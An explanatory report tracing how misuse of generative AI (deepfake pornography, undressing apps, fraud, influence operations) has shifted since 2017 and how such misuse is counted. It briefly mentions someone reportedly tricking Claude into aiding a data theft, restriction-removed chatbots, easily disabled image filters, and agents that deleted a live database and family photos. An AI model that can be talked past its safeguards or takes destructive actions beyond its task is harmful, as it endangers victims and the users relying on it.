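# How misuse of generative AI has shifted since 2017, and whether the next shift can be predicted

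## What counts as misuse of generative AI and how it is counted

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video, usually in response to a request in ordinary language. People have misused it since 2017, at first mainly to put the faces of real women into pornography. Later they also used it for influence operations (covert, organised efforts to sway public opinion), fraud, hacking and research with weapons potential. The newer kinds of misuse have not replaced the older ones, and several have grown at the same time. A shift is a change over time in what people misuse AI for, who does it or how they do it.

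Developers, police and legislators want to predict the next shift because frontier models, the most capable at a given date, reach the public before anyone knows all the ways people will use them. How much warning they get depends on the lead time, the interval between the first sign that a kind of misuse is possible and its appearance at scale. Estimating the lead time is hard because it requires a definition of misuse that different people apply in the same way, and a count that rises when misuse rises and not for other reasons, and both are difficult to get.

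### What the terms cover

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI tool by a person or group in a way that may cause harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly list of new entries in a public database of AI harms, includes an everyday example. In January 2026, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated image of a missing puppy called Hazel to get a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, to pay a fake vet's bill.

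Using generative AI counts as misuse only when someone intends to deceive. The definition excludes accidents and model errors, however much damage they do, as well as lawyers who file briefs citing court decisions that a chatbot invented. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 makes the same distinction. It lists a coding tool that reportedly deleted a company's live database during a routine job separately from a case in which someone reportedly tricked the chatbot Claude into helping to steal Mexican government data.

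Other writers use "misuse" much more loosely. *Emerging threats in AI* (2026), a review of research, sorts misuse into nine domains that include biased algorithms, environmental damage and unreliable systems. Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey from Stanford University, describes the same public database as a record of "ethical misuse" and gives self-driving cars that kill pedestrians as an example. A published figure for AI misuse may therefore include many car crashes. Categories can be hard to apply even for trained coders with a written codebook. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, had two such coders independently classify reported AI incidents involving children, and the distinction between improper and malicious use was among those they agreed on least.

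Misuse has to be defined by the user's intent, because the tool alone rarely shows whether a use is harmful. A capability is dual-use if it serves both helpful and harmful ends. For example, an image generator that can draw a lifelike puppy for an animal shelter's poster can also draw one for Hazel's owners. *Emerging threats in AI* notes that the language models behind digital assistants can also produce convincing disinformation, and that the image tools of the creative industries can also produce deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos of a real person doing or saying something that never happened. Developers can seldom remove the harmful uses of such a capability and keep the helpful ones.

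Developers rely instead on safeguards, which are any measures they take to stop misuse. They may filter the training data, train the model to refuse requests such as one for a threatening message to a former partner, block certain requests or ban accounts. Blocking and banning work only while the model runs on the developer's own computers. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter, so once the files are released, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or enforce rules on its use. Someone who runs one on a home laptop to summarise medical letters gains privacy because nothing leaves the laptop, but so does someone who uses it to write letters from a fake bank.

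An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. A user who asks one to tidy a computer desktop does not approve each file it moves. In one case on Atherton's list, an agent given that job allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs. Nobody meant harm, so it was an accident, but the same ability to act on a computer unattended is useful to anyone trying to break into another person's computer.

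### What moves misuse

How misuse shifts depends on what the tools can do, what rewards it brings, and what others block or punish. The reward can be money, status among friends, political gain or sexual gratification, and some of the most common abuses make no money.

Each of these can change misuse on its own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a wave of fake Joann websites that scammers put up after the American fabric retailer filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. The sites offered deep discounts, and shoppers who entered their card details received nothing. The tools were presumably much the same in the weeks before and after the filing, but the incentive had changed because shoppers were more likely to believe absurdly low prices from a failing chain.

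Suppose instead that the incentive stays the same and the capability changes. AI tools let criminals copy a real website in minutes, translate it and put up dozens of variants without writing any code. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the extra harm that someone can do with an AI tool, compared with not using it. Here the uplift is largely saved labour, which makes it worthwhile to fake shops that were once too small to target. Finally, suppose that one website builder starts to refuse such jobs while everything else stays the same. Some scammers would give up, and others would switch to another builder or another fraud. Displacement is the part of a shift that comes from blocking one route in this way.

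Removing a safeguard also affects misuse. In July 2025 xAI relaxed the safety filters on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and within hours screenshots of Grok producing antisemitic abuse and praising Hitler had spread across the platform. The users who prompted these outputs probably wanted the same things before the filters were relaxed.

The causes of real shifts are seldom this easy to separate. Booth (2026) notes in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that deepfake incidents multiplied as deepfakes became more realistic and easier to make. A tool that is easier to use changes people's incentives as well as their capabilities. To tell which cause was at work, we need to know when misuse rose and by how much, and that depends on the records.

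### Four kinds of record

People who misuse AI have good reason to hide it, so nearly all claims about the amount and kinds of misuse rest on four types of indirect evidence.

Incident databases are public collections of reported AI harms, built mostly from news stories. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's *AIM* (2025), which scans the news automatically. All three are biased towards events that journalists find worth reporting, and the first two also depend on someone submitting the event. The OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that its entries probably cover only a subset of all incidents.

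Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and warned that a database which defines an incident as a single event will miss harms that build up over months or years. Such a database can record fake nudes of pupils circulating at a school, which have a date and a place, but not a gradual loss of trust in photographs.

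AI developers and security firms publish threat reports about misuse they have found and stopped. These reports are useful because the developer can see the account and the requests, so it knows that someone used AI and for what. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and it cannot count the cases it failed to catch, or misuse on other services or of open-weight models that people run on their own machines. If one report has five cases and the next has eight, the increase may reflect more misuse, a bigger investigation team or a different view of what is worth publishing.

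Threat reports also end up in the other records. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported that it had blocked attempts to use its models for biological weapons, missile guidance and cyberattacks. The OECD's monitor lists two incidents, dated 10 and 11 September, that both appear to come from that disclosure. So when a threat report and an incident database match, one may be the source of the other.

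Hotlines and platforms are the third source of evidence. A hotline such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation takes reports of child sexual abuse images, and social networks publish totals for posts removed and accounts closed. These totals count detections, so they rise when a platform installs a better filter or a campaign tells victims where to complain. They also include the filter's mistakes. According to Atherton's list for the summer of 2026, the automated moderation of the chat service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. A table of closed accounts would include those users alongside actual offenders.

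New laws also affect these numbers. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, now require developers to report the most serious incidents to the authorities. Atherton's summer list includes two cases under the US Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images or video of a real person made or shared without consent. The same conduct a few years earlier could not have produced a case under that law, so a chart of such cases starts at zero regardless of how people behaved.

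Official loss figures are totals of the losses victims report to police, banks or complaint centres such as the FBI's. Many victims never report, out of shame or because the sum is small and they are unlikely to recover it. Those who do report often cannot know whether AI played a part. The OECD's monitor describes a syndicate in Taiwan whose staff used AI voice-changing software to pass as women in romance scams, taking more than NT$900 million from over 20,000 people before police arrested 57 suspects. The victims would have had little reason to mention the software when they complained. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told Booth that reports of scams on Facebook or Instagram name the platforms' owner, Meta, but not the tools the scammers used. More than a third of the database's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer. Totals for "AI-enabled" losses are therefore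 either too low or based partly on guesses about how often fraudsters use AI.

### The AI Incident Database as a worked case

Journalists and researchers quote the AI Incident Database more readily than any of these other records, and its own staff call it the world's standard measure of AI harms. Since it opened in 2020, members of the public have submitted news reports, and human editors have checked that AI was sufficiently involved. Several reports of one event become a single entry. Stanford HAI, which bases its yearly chart on the database, finds that this care improves the entries but slows them down, and that coverage is skewed toward English-language media and highly visible cases.

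The number of incidents appears to have risen sharply. Booth reports growth of 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Stanford's annual counts show a similar rise, from fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

The counts for past years keep changing, however. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, a rise of 32.3%. A year later Reuel reported 233 for 2024, a rise of 56.4%, which implies about 149 for 2023. Editors had evidently added about 26 incidents to the 2023 count in the meantime. Because the latest year is always the least complete, the first published growth figure will tend to be too low.

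That is hard to correct for because the rate of late entries depends on where the editors look. In the spring of 2026, Atherton searched the Southeastern European press for cases the database had missed. The additions included a scam video that reportedly used a Croatian footballer's likeness in 2023 and advertisements from 2024 that used well-known Bulgarians to sell medical products. Anyone who checked the database in 2024 for such scams in the Balkans would have found none of these.

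In the summer Atherton did the same for Kosovo. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 had 101 new entries, the next had 108 and the spring roundup had 109. The number then rose to 148. Going by their titles, 14 of the 25 new entries on political manipulation concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

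Atherton told Booth that part of the overall rise reflects closer media scrutiny. Reuel cites wider use of AI, greater public awareness and more willingness to report incidents. Nobody has measured how much any of these factors contributes, though the OECD has come closest by dividing incidents by the volume of AI news. Its monitor's monthly total peaked at 435 in January 2026, but according to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. In a conference talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), OECD staff called the relative rate stable. By either account, incidents have not risen steeply relative to AI news.

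Misuse may still be growing. The share of AI news that covers harm would also hold steady if harm rose in step with the use of AI, because wider use generates more news of every sort. It would fall if newspapers simply printed more about data centres and share prices. The OECD figures count only against the claim that reports of harm are growing faster than other news about AI.

Incident totals mean even less than trends, because each collection sets its own threshold for what to include. The OECD's monitor also lists hazards, which are events that might lead to harm. In September 2026 these included a bank chief's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could crash Bitcoin. *Emerging threats in AI* reprints a chart showing 7,979 incidents worldwide for 2024, about 34 times Reuel's figure for the same year. Jiao and colleagues assembled 1,331 child-related incidents, of which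 1,143 came from the OECD and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Li and colleagues excluded the OECD's monitor from their study, citing its automatic curation and overly broad definition of an incident.

The database is better used to compare one kind of harm with another. The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at MIT, uses a language model to sort each entry by type of harm, cause and severity. About half of all entries involve deliberate harm, so the raw total is at best a very diluted measure of misuse. Booth, using the tracker, reports that incidents with malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022, while the database as a whole grew less than fourfold by Stanford's count. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. A general surge of interest in AI could not by itself produce this mix of rises and falls, but a change in what interests editors could.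 OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds such changes, with some of its 14 themes gaining coverage relative to the rest and others fading.

MIT warns that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable, that reports vary in quality, and that the classifier will sometimes disagree with experts. It advises users to treat trends in the data as indicative and check them by other means.

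The experts disagree with each other too. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which the team calls only "fair". Several language models agreed at least that well with the verdict the reviewers reached after discussion, but that is a low bar, and ten incidents is a very small sample. Broad categories such as fraud or discrimination are probably still reliable despite this much disagreement, but a claim that misuse is becoming more severe probably is not.

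Every entry counts as one, regardless of severity. The summer list includes both a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice and a platform reportedly used by scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds.

The right divisor for turning any of these counts into a rate depends on the question. The risk per use of a tool would be the count divided by the number of requests or active users. Neither number is public in a consistent form, although ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* cites an estimate that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. Entries in the database grew about 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025. If requests grew faster than that, each request became less likely to lead to a reported incident, even as the number of people harmed went up.

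Li and colleagues found that most reported incidents hurt people who had not been using the system. The risk to victims should therefore be calculated per person who could be targeted, including anyone a scammer might call or a classmate might photograph, rather than per user. For tracking shifts, the most useful measure is the share of all frauds, or of all complaints about intimate images, that involved AI. Measuring that share would mean asking about AI in every case, including those that turn out not to involve it, and asking in the same way each year.

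Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, is collaborating with the AI Incident Database on a framework that borrows from disease surveillance, where officials have long had to determine whether a rise in recorded cases means that more people are ill or that more people are seeing a doctor. Epidemiologists can check by testing a sample of people who feel well. A similar check is difficult for fake intimate images, because the person pictured may never find out that the image exists.

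## 2017–2023: from face-swapped pornography to open image models and chatbots

The first widespread misuse of generative AI was making fake sexual images of real women. On 2 November 2017, a user of the discussion site Reddit called "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name, where members put the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. The term "deepfake" comes from that username. The software trained a neural network on pictures of two people until it could redraw one person's face with the other's expression, then did this for every frame of a video.

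The forum's founder gave the code away, and volunteers kept improving it. VICE reported that by mid-January 2018 forum members had turned it into FakeApp, a program that people without coding skills could run, with varying success. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the code was already public, and the earliest website devoted to deepfake pornography was registered that month.

### The 2019 count and the first undressing apps

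Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) made the first large count of these videos in *The State of Deepfakes*, a report for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. In June and July 2019 they found 14,678 deepfake videos online, up 84% from 7,964 the previous December, though they described the increase as almost 100%. Pornographic videos made up 96% of the total, and all of their targets were women.

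Both DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) and IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported the 96% figure on the day the report came out. All of this coverage relies on the same count by Deeptrace. The team counted every video displayed on the specialist pornography sites, 13,254 in total. On the ten most popular general pornography sites, they searched for the word "deepfake" and found 802 videos. The remaining videos, about 620, came from elsewhere, mostly YouTube. There the team counted only videos from channels that mainly publish deepfakes, because a keyword search returned too many videos about deepfakes.

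A method like this will miss a larger share of the harmless or political deepfakes than of the pornographic ones, since pornography sites have good reason to label their contents. Even if the team had missed nine out of ten of the non-pornographic videos, pornography would still have made up about 69% of the total. The team also kept largely to the English-speaking internet and, as Ajder told IEEE Spectrum, mostly skipped the dark web.

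Of the women in the pornographic videos, 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter of the targets were South Korean pop singers. The four largest specialist sites for which the team had figures had drawn more than 134 million views, and all the specialist sites carried advertising. Customers could also order a video of someone they chose. Prices started at $2.99 on an automated service, and an individual seller on an online marketplace might charge $30.

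The best known of the early undressing apps, DeepNude, went online on 23 June 2019. It took a photograph of a clothed woman and within 30 seconds produced a version in which she appeared naked. It worked only on women, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. The free version put a large watermark over the result, while the $50 version had only a small label reading "fake". Four days after the launch, the journalist Samantha Cole wrote a critical article about the app, and so many people then tried to download it that its servers failed. The makers withdrew it, announcing that the world was not ready for DeepNude, and three weeks later sold it to an anonymous buyer for $30,000. Copies were already circulating, and two new services offered what they said was an improved version, at prices from $1 a photo to $20 for a month of unlimited use.

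Within two weeks of the withdrawal, someone had also launched an undressing bot on the messaging service Telegram. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, concluded that it probably ran an open-source version of DeepNude. The processing ran on remote servers, so people could use the bot from a phone. It was free, but users could pay 100 roubles (about $1.50) for a set of coins to spend on skipping the queue and removing the watermark.

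By the end of July 2020, users had posted 104,852 of the bot's images in two public channels, roughly three times as many as three months earlier. The researchers used this figure as an estimate of the number of women targeted. It could be too high if some women appeared more than once, but the researchers thought the true number was probably much higher because the count left out an unknown number of images that users kept to themselves.

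In a poll of the bot's users, 70% said they were mainly interested in private individuals and 16% in celebrities. These percentages are rough because anyone in the channel could answer, but most of the pictures the researchers saw also seemed to come from social media pages or private messages. A decent face swap needed hundreds of pictures of the target, and mainly famous women had that many online. An app that needs only one picture works just as well on a classmate or a former girlfriend. The move from celebrities to private women therefore began about three years before the image generators of 2022.

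### What held abuse back before 2022

The numbers were still small by later standards. The 13 deepfake forums that published their membership in 2019 had fewer than 96,000 members in total, counting people once for each forum they joined.

Making a convincing video took skill, equipment and time. Ajder and colleagues noted in 2019 that many of the downloadable programs required some knowledge of programming and a powerful graphics processor, although detailed tutorials had begun to appear. One commercial service asked customers for 250 photographs of the target and needed two days to process them.

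The results were also often poor. Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum that viewers had to willingly suspend disbelief to accept a face swap, and that people watching pornography readily do so. This partly explains why pornography came first. People may watch a video they know is fake, and it humiliates the woman either way, whereas fraud works only if the victim is fooled. Deeptrace did describe one large fraud, in which thieves took $243,000 from a British energy firm in March 2019 by imitating the voice of its parent company's chief executive. The firm's insurer said the voice was synthetic but released no recording to prove it.

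Text-to-image generators were no more useful to abusers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the technology of the period as unstable and incoherent. Most systems relied on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images and a second tries to distinguish them from real ones. GANs could do narrow tasks, such as digitally undressing a person in a photograph, but struggled to generate complicated scenes on request. The most accessible text-to-image tools required technical expertise and left visible flaws that showed the pictures were artificial. In 2021, an abuser could use a slow face-swapping tool or a quick undressing bot, but neither could depict a chosen person in any situation the user described.

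### DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and DreamBooth

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It turned a sentence into a high-resolution, often nearly photographic picture in seconds. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, so people could use it only by sending requests to the company.

The safeguards began with the training data. OpenAI said its engineers had trained classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to recognise sexual and violent pictures. They started with a few hundred examples of each kind, had people label the doubtful cases, and then ran the classifiers on hundreds of millions of images. They set the classifiers to discard uncertain cases too. This filtering removed about 5% of the images, most of them harmless. OpenAI accepted this loss because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget.

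OpenAI also tested the filter by training two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When asked for explicit pictures, the filtered copy generally produced less explicit ones. But the filter also cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%, and when asked for "a ceo", the filtered copy drew almost nothing but men. The engineers largely corrected the imbalance in the captions by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

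According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company added to its initial filtering by blocking photorealistic faces of real people, rejecting requests and uploaded images that its filters judged to break the rules, and using staff and software to watch for abuse. It also admitted users gradually. Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* reported in May 2022 that users had made over 3 million images and that OpenAI would now admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list. The company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed a violation in about 30% of those, or at most about 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared.

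In August 2022 the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which did much the same thing, and published the model's files for anyone to download. In a statement to the US House of Representatives, Stability AI (2023) said it did so to promote access for all, since developers could then adapt the model and build on it. The recommended version needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers have.

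Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally, and a classifier that removed undesirable images from the output but whose settings could be "readily adjusted". Kamachee and colleagues judge that neither was a real obstacle. Nobody can enforce a licence on someone running a program at home, and a user could switch off the classifier with trivial effort. The company had tested the model with a group of early users, but reportedly not for its potential to produce sexual images of real people.

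Stability AI had also trained the model on LAION-5B, a poorly filtered collection of images from the web. It contained a good deal of pornography and, as researchers later found, some child sexual abuse material. The model's documentation, which the hosting company DeepInfra reproduces, warned that the collection contained adult material and that the model was not fit for use in a product without further safety measures. *Safe Latent Diffusion* tested the model and measured a significant amount of inappropriate output.

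Misuse began before the model's official release. Its files leaked, and ActuIA reported that users of the anonymous forum 4chan were soon using them to make nude pictures of celebrities.

Most early misuse involved celebrities, because the model had learned to draw them from the many captioned pictures on the web but could not draw private individuals. DreamBooth, a method published in 2022, removed this limit. It uses three to five photographs to adjust an existing image model so that a new word stands for one particular subject, and the user can then ask for that subject in any setting. People can use it to make pictures of their pets, or harmful images of a colleague. Hobbyists could apply the method to Stable Diffusion because they had the model's files. They also trained versions of the model on pornography and built interfaces that required no technical skill. "Nudifier" websites later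 built on this work and needed only one picture, such as a school yearbook photo.

### How far the two releases can be compared

Two companies released DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion four months apart, with similar abilities but very different safeguards, which comes close to a natural experiment. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone successfully used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale, although other researchers did get some sexual content past its filters. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making such images. Greater capability cannot explain this difference, since Stable Diffusion's documentation warned that it might not generate faces and people properly. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that a small number of models caused most of the harm, and that these models shared pornographic training data, open weights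 and weak safeguards.

Access differed as well as safeguards. In May 2022 OpenAI was admitting at most 1,000 people a week, while anyone could download Stable Diffusion from the day it was released. A system with fewer users would have fewer abusers even with the same filters. Jang's low figure for violations also comes from early users whom OpenAI had described as trusted, and who were presumably the least likely to test the limits.

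People could also choose between the two models, and those who wanted sexual images had a reason to choose the one that would make them, which explains some of the contrast. Had Stable Diffusion never appeared, some of them would have tried harder to get round OpenAI's filters, and others would have kept using the Telegram bots. The comparison is therefore better evidence of where abusers went than of how many there would have been without Stable Diffusion. Abuse was also already increasing, as the tripling of the Telegram images in 2020 shows.

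Evidence of abuse is also easier to find for Stable Diffusion than for DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion users swapped tips in public and sold services, while someone who got a forbidden picture out of DALL-E 2 had good reason to keep quiet about it and the account that made it.

Finally, OpenAI applied all its safeguards at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered. The GLIDE test is cleaner because only the data differed, but it measured what a model produces on request, and abuse depends on many other things. OpenAI filtered so strictly because it is easy to teach a model new things later, but that is also easy for anyone who holds the model's files. Filtering an open-weight model therefore means abusers have to retrain it, which will deter some of them. They have no opportunity to retrain a model that stays on the company's computers.

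The safeguards still matter despite these objections, because publishing the files caused some of the other differences. Stable Diffusion had so many users partly because Stability AI could not stop anyone from using it.

### The growth that followed

In September 2023, thirteen months after the release of Stable Diffusion, 34 undressing services received more than 24 million unique visitors. The figure comes from *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report for Graphika, a company that maps online networks. Lakatos describes a trade that had moved from custom orders on niche forums to an automated business with its own marketing. The services ran on open-source image generators, according to Graphika, as reported in PetaPixel's *AI Image Apps That ‘Undress’ Women Are on the Rise* (2023).

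The 24 million figure is an estimate from one month of web traffic data. If it adds up the visitors to each site, it counts a person who tried three services three times, and many visitors must have left without making an image. There is no equivalent earlier figure, so it shows the size of the trade in 2023 but gives little indication of how fast it grew. For comparison, DeepNude's website received about 545,000 visits in June 2019, most of them probably within a single day.

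Other measures show growth. Graphika found that links to such services on Reddit and X rose by 2,408% during 2023, according to Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024). This measures how heavily the services advertised, and a percentage that large usually means a small starting number. Graphika also found 52 Telegram groups with at least a million users that gave access to these services. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, reported a 400% rise between 2022 and 2023 in discussion threads about making sexual fakes of private individuals. Both companies sell monitoring, so they gain when the problem looks large, but their separate counts of advertisements and conversations both rose steeply.

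Much of the advertising was done for profit. Bellingcat traced four undressing services to a loose network of real companies and people, though the supposed chief executive of one service was an AI-generated picture. Sellers in 2019 already made money from sexual fakes, but each had to train a model or rent out an ageing one. After 2022, sellers could get a capable image generator for free and spend the money on finding customers.

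Some of the customers were schoolchildren. At a high school in New Jersey, a boy made pornographic deepfakes of girls he studied with. Twenty girls from one small town in Spain, the youngest of them 11 and the oldest 17, reported that AI apps had been used against them. Bellingcat reported that in February 2024 Spanish police were investigating images of underage girls that one of the four services had generated.

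The figure that newspapers and legislators quote most often for the growth in AI abuse of children comes from the CyberTipline, the national hotline of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The hotline received 4,700 reports of AI-generated content in 2023, which NCMEC described to Reuters as a nascent problem. According to the child-protection organisation Thorn, it received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, a rise that NCMEC puts at 1,325%.

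The 67,000 figure counts reports, not images or children. Kamachee and colleagues point out that the category covers AI-generated abuse material and other sexual exploitation of children that involves generative AI, such as grooming guides and the use of undressing apps. Most CyberTipline reports come from technology companies, and the AI total depends on whether a company notices and records that AI was involved.

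The timing suggests that companies' search and labelling practices greatly affected the number of reports. According to HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*, the hotline received 6,835 reports involving generative AI in the first half of 2024. That leaves about 60,000 of the year's 67,000 for the second half, nearly nine times as many. Abuse probably did increase during the year, but a jump of that size looks more like one or more large companies starting to search for such material, or to label it. Even 67,000 reports would be only about 0.3% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC (2026) counted in 2025.

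### The 191 cases

By then, misuse extended beyond sexual imagery. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone could then generate fluent text as easily as images. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined what people were doing with these tools. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Jigsaw (a Google unit that studies online threats) and Google's charitable arm.

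The study covers 191 cases of misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. The researchers found the reports with a program that scans social networks, blogs and news sites, and by keyword search, then removed duplicates and irrelevant articles. Two of them read each report independently, noted the tactics used, and settled disagreements by discussion. They also noted the goal wherever the report gave enough context for an educated guess.

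The resulting taxonomy has two branches. The first covers ten ways of using a tool's normal abilities for a bad purpose. It sorts fakes of people by whether the person exists, whether the fake operates in real time or is a still depiction, and what it is for. Using a cloned voice to phone voters as the president is impersonation, adding smiles to a photograph of protesters is appropriated likeness, and inventing an activist with a generated face is sockpuppeting. Sexual images of adults and of children have their own categories because developers generally forbid them whatever the purpose. The second branch covers attacks on the AI systems themselves, such as tricking a model into ignoring its rules or corrupting its training data.

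The most common goal was to manipulate opinion (27%), followed by making money from products or services (21%), scams and fraud (18%) and harassment (6%). The paper describes these as shares of reported cases, but they are shares of 249 uses of tactics, so a case involving three tactics counts three times. Of the 249 uses, 37 were by researchers looking for weaknesses, which few people would call misuse. Excluding those changes the shares to roughly 31%, 24%, 21% and 8% but leaves their order the same.

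The 6% figure for harassment understates the sexual abuse in these cases, because the authors recorded only one main goal for each case. Of the 31 uses of sexual imagery, 13 are classed under making money, 12 under harassment, three under child abuse, and the other three under fraud and opinion. These 31 uses make up about 12% of the total, twice the figure for harassment. Comparisons with the counts from Graphika or the CyberTipline should therefore use tactics rather than goals.

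In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used features the tools already offered. The authors found only two attacks on AI systems outside research. One was a tool that artists can use to spoil their pictures as training data, and the other was a chatbot altered to remove its restrictions. They concluded that most misuse needed minimal technical expertise. They did not grade the skill in each case, so this is a judgement about the tactics, but it is hard to disagree with, since asking a chatbot for 50 product reviews, for example, takes little technical skill.

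Typical misuse of chatbots in this period was closer to the 50 reviews than to the elaborate hacking many people expected. Much of the text in the study came from content farms, which used a model to write articles or books in bulk, put them on sites such as Amazon and collected the sales or advertising revenue. Other people used chatbots to write biographies and posts for fake social media accounts, or to help with phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that seems to come from a trusted source in order to steal passwords or money. Only three of the 249 uses were cyberattacks.

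That last number is probably too low, for reasons the study largely concedes. Like the incident databases, it depends on what journalists choose to cover, and its keywords were in English. Someone who uses a model to disguise malicious code will try not to be noticed, and a company that discovers the code may say nothing. The study also notes that its results describe a period when most tools took only written requests, and the researchers expected the pattern to change once people could prompt a model with pictures and video. Li and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion from their own set of incidents, tracing most of them to how people used the tools rather than to technical faults. They too relied on published reports, so both sets miss attacks that nobody reports.

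### Tactics with more than one use

Marchal and colleagues also tabulate how often people used each tactic for each goal. The table below shows the six most common tactics for the four most common goals.

| Tactic | Manipulating opinion | Making money | Fraud | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a real person | 20 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
| Producing or spreading content in bulk | 5 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
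| Inventing fake people | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Fabricating evidence or events | 14 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Sexual images of adults | 1 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| Altering a real person's likeness | 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The table records only one goal per case, so it cannot show a single person pursuing two, but it does show which methods are useful to people with quite different goals. Impersonation is the clearest example, with almost equal numbers for politics and for fraud. The software that makes a candidate appear to insult voters can also make a television presenter appear to recommend an investment, so improvements that one group funds or shares online help the other. Fabricated evidence hardly appears under fraud, although criminals could use false documents to get past identity checks. A low number may mean that a method does not suit a purpose, or only that few people had tried it by March 2024.

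Misuse can spread from one area to another when people adopt a method that already works for a different goal. They have little left to invent, so the new abuse may develop much faster than the original did. Sexual images went through several such steps. People first made them for their own use and to share with other enthusiasts. Sellers then found that customers would pay, and after 2022 pupils began to use the sellers' apps to bully classmates.

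Blackmail came next. The 2020 report on the Telegram bot had included a diagram of how someone might extort money with its images, but could not establish how widely this was happening. Marchal and colleagues found such blackmail in the news reports they studied, and their list of fraud strategies includes the use of sexual images made from victims' public social media photographs. NCMEC staff told Axios that the blackmail of children became much faster in late 2023, whereas contact between offender and child had previously lasted days or even years. An offender with a fake image does not have to persuade a child to send a real one, which used to take up much of that time. But offenders can also rush a child without AI, so the faster pace does not show how many of them used it.

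## 2024: the election warnings and what influence operations did with AI

About two billion people could vote in 2024, and many officials expected generative AI to flood their elections with fakes convincing enough to sway them. Manipulating public opinion was already the most common goal in the cases that Marchal and colleagues collected from 2023 and early 2024. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying them. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In the United States, people spoke of the "first AI election", a label that The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) revisited.

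### Counting the fakes

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the most detailed review of individual cases. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan took every case on WIRED magazine's list of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide and asked whether its maker meant to deceive anyone. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no such intent. For example, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes.

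Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American charity, which found "cheap fakes" (deceptions made with ordinary editing) seven times as often as AI fakes in the US campaign. In a cheap fake from India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

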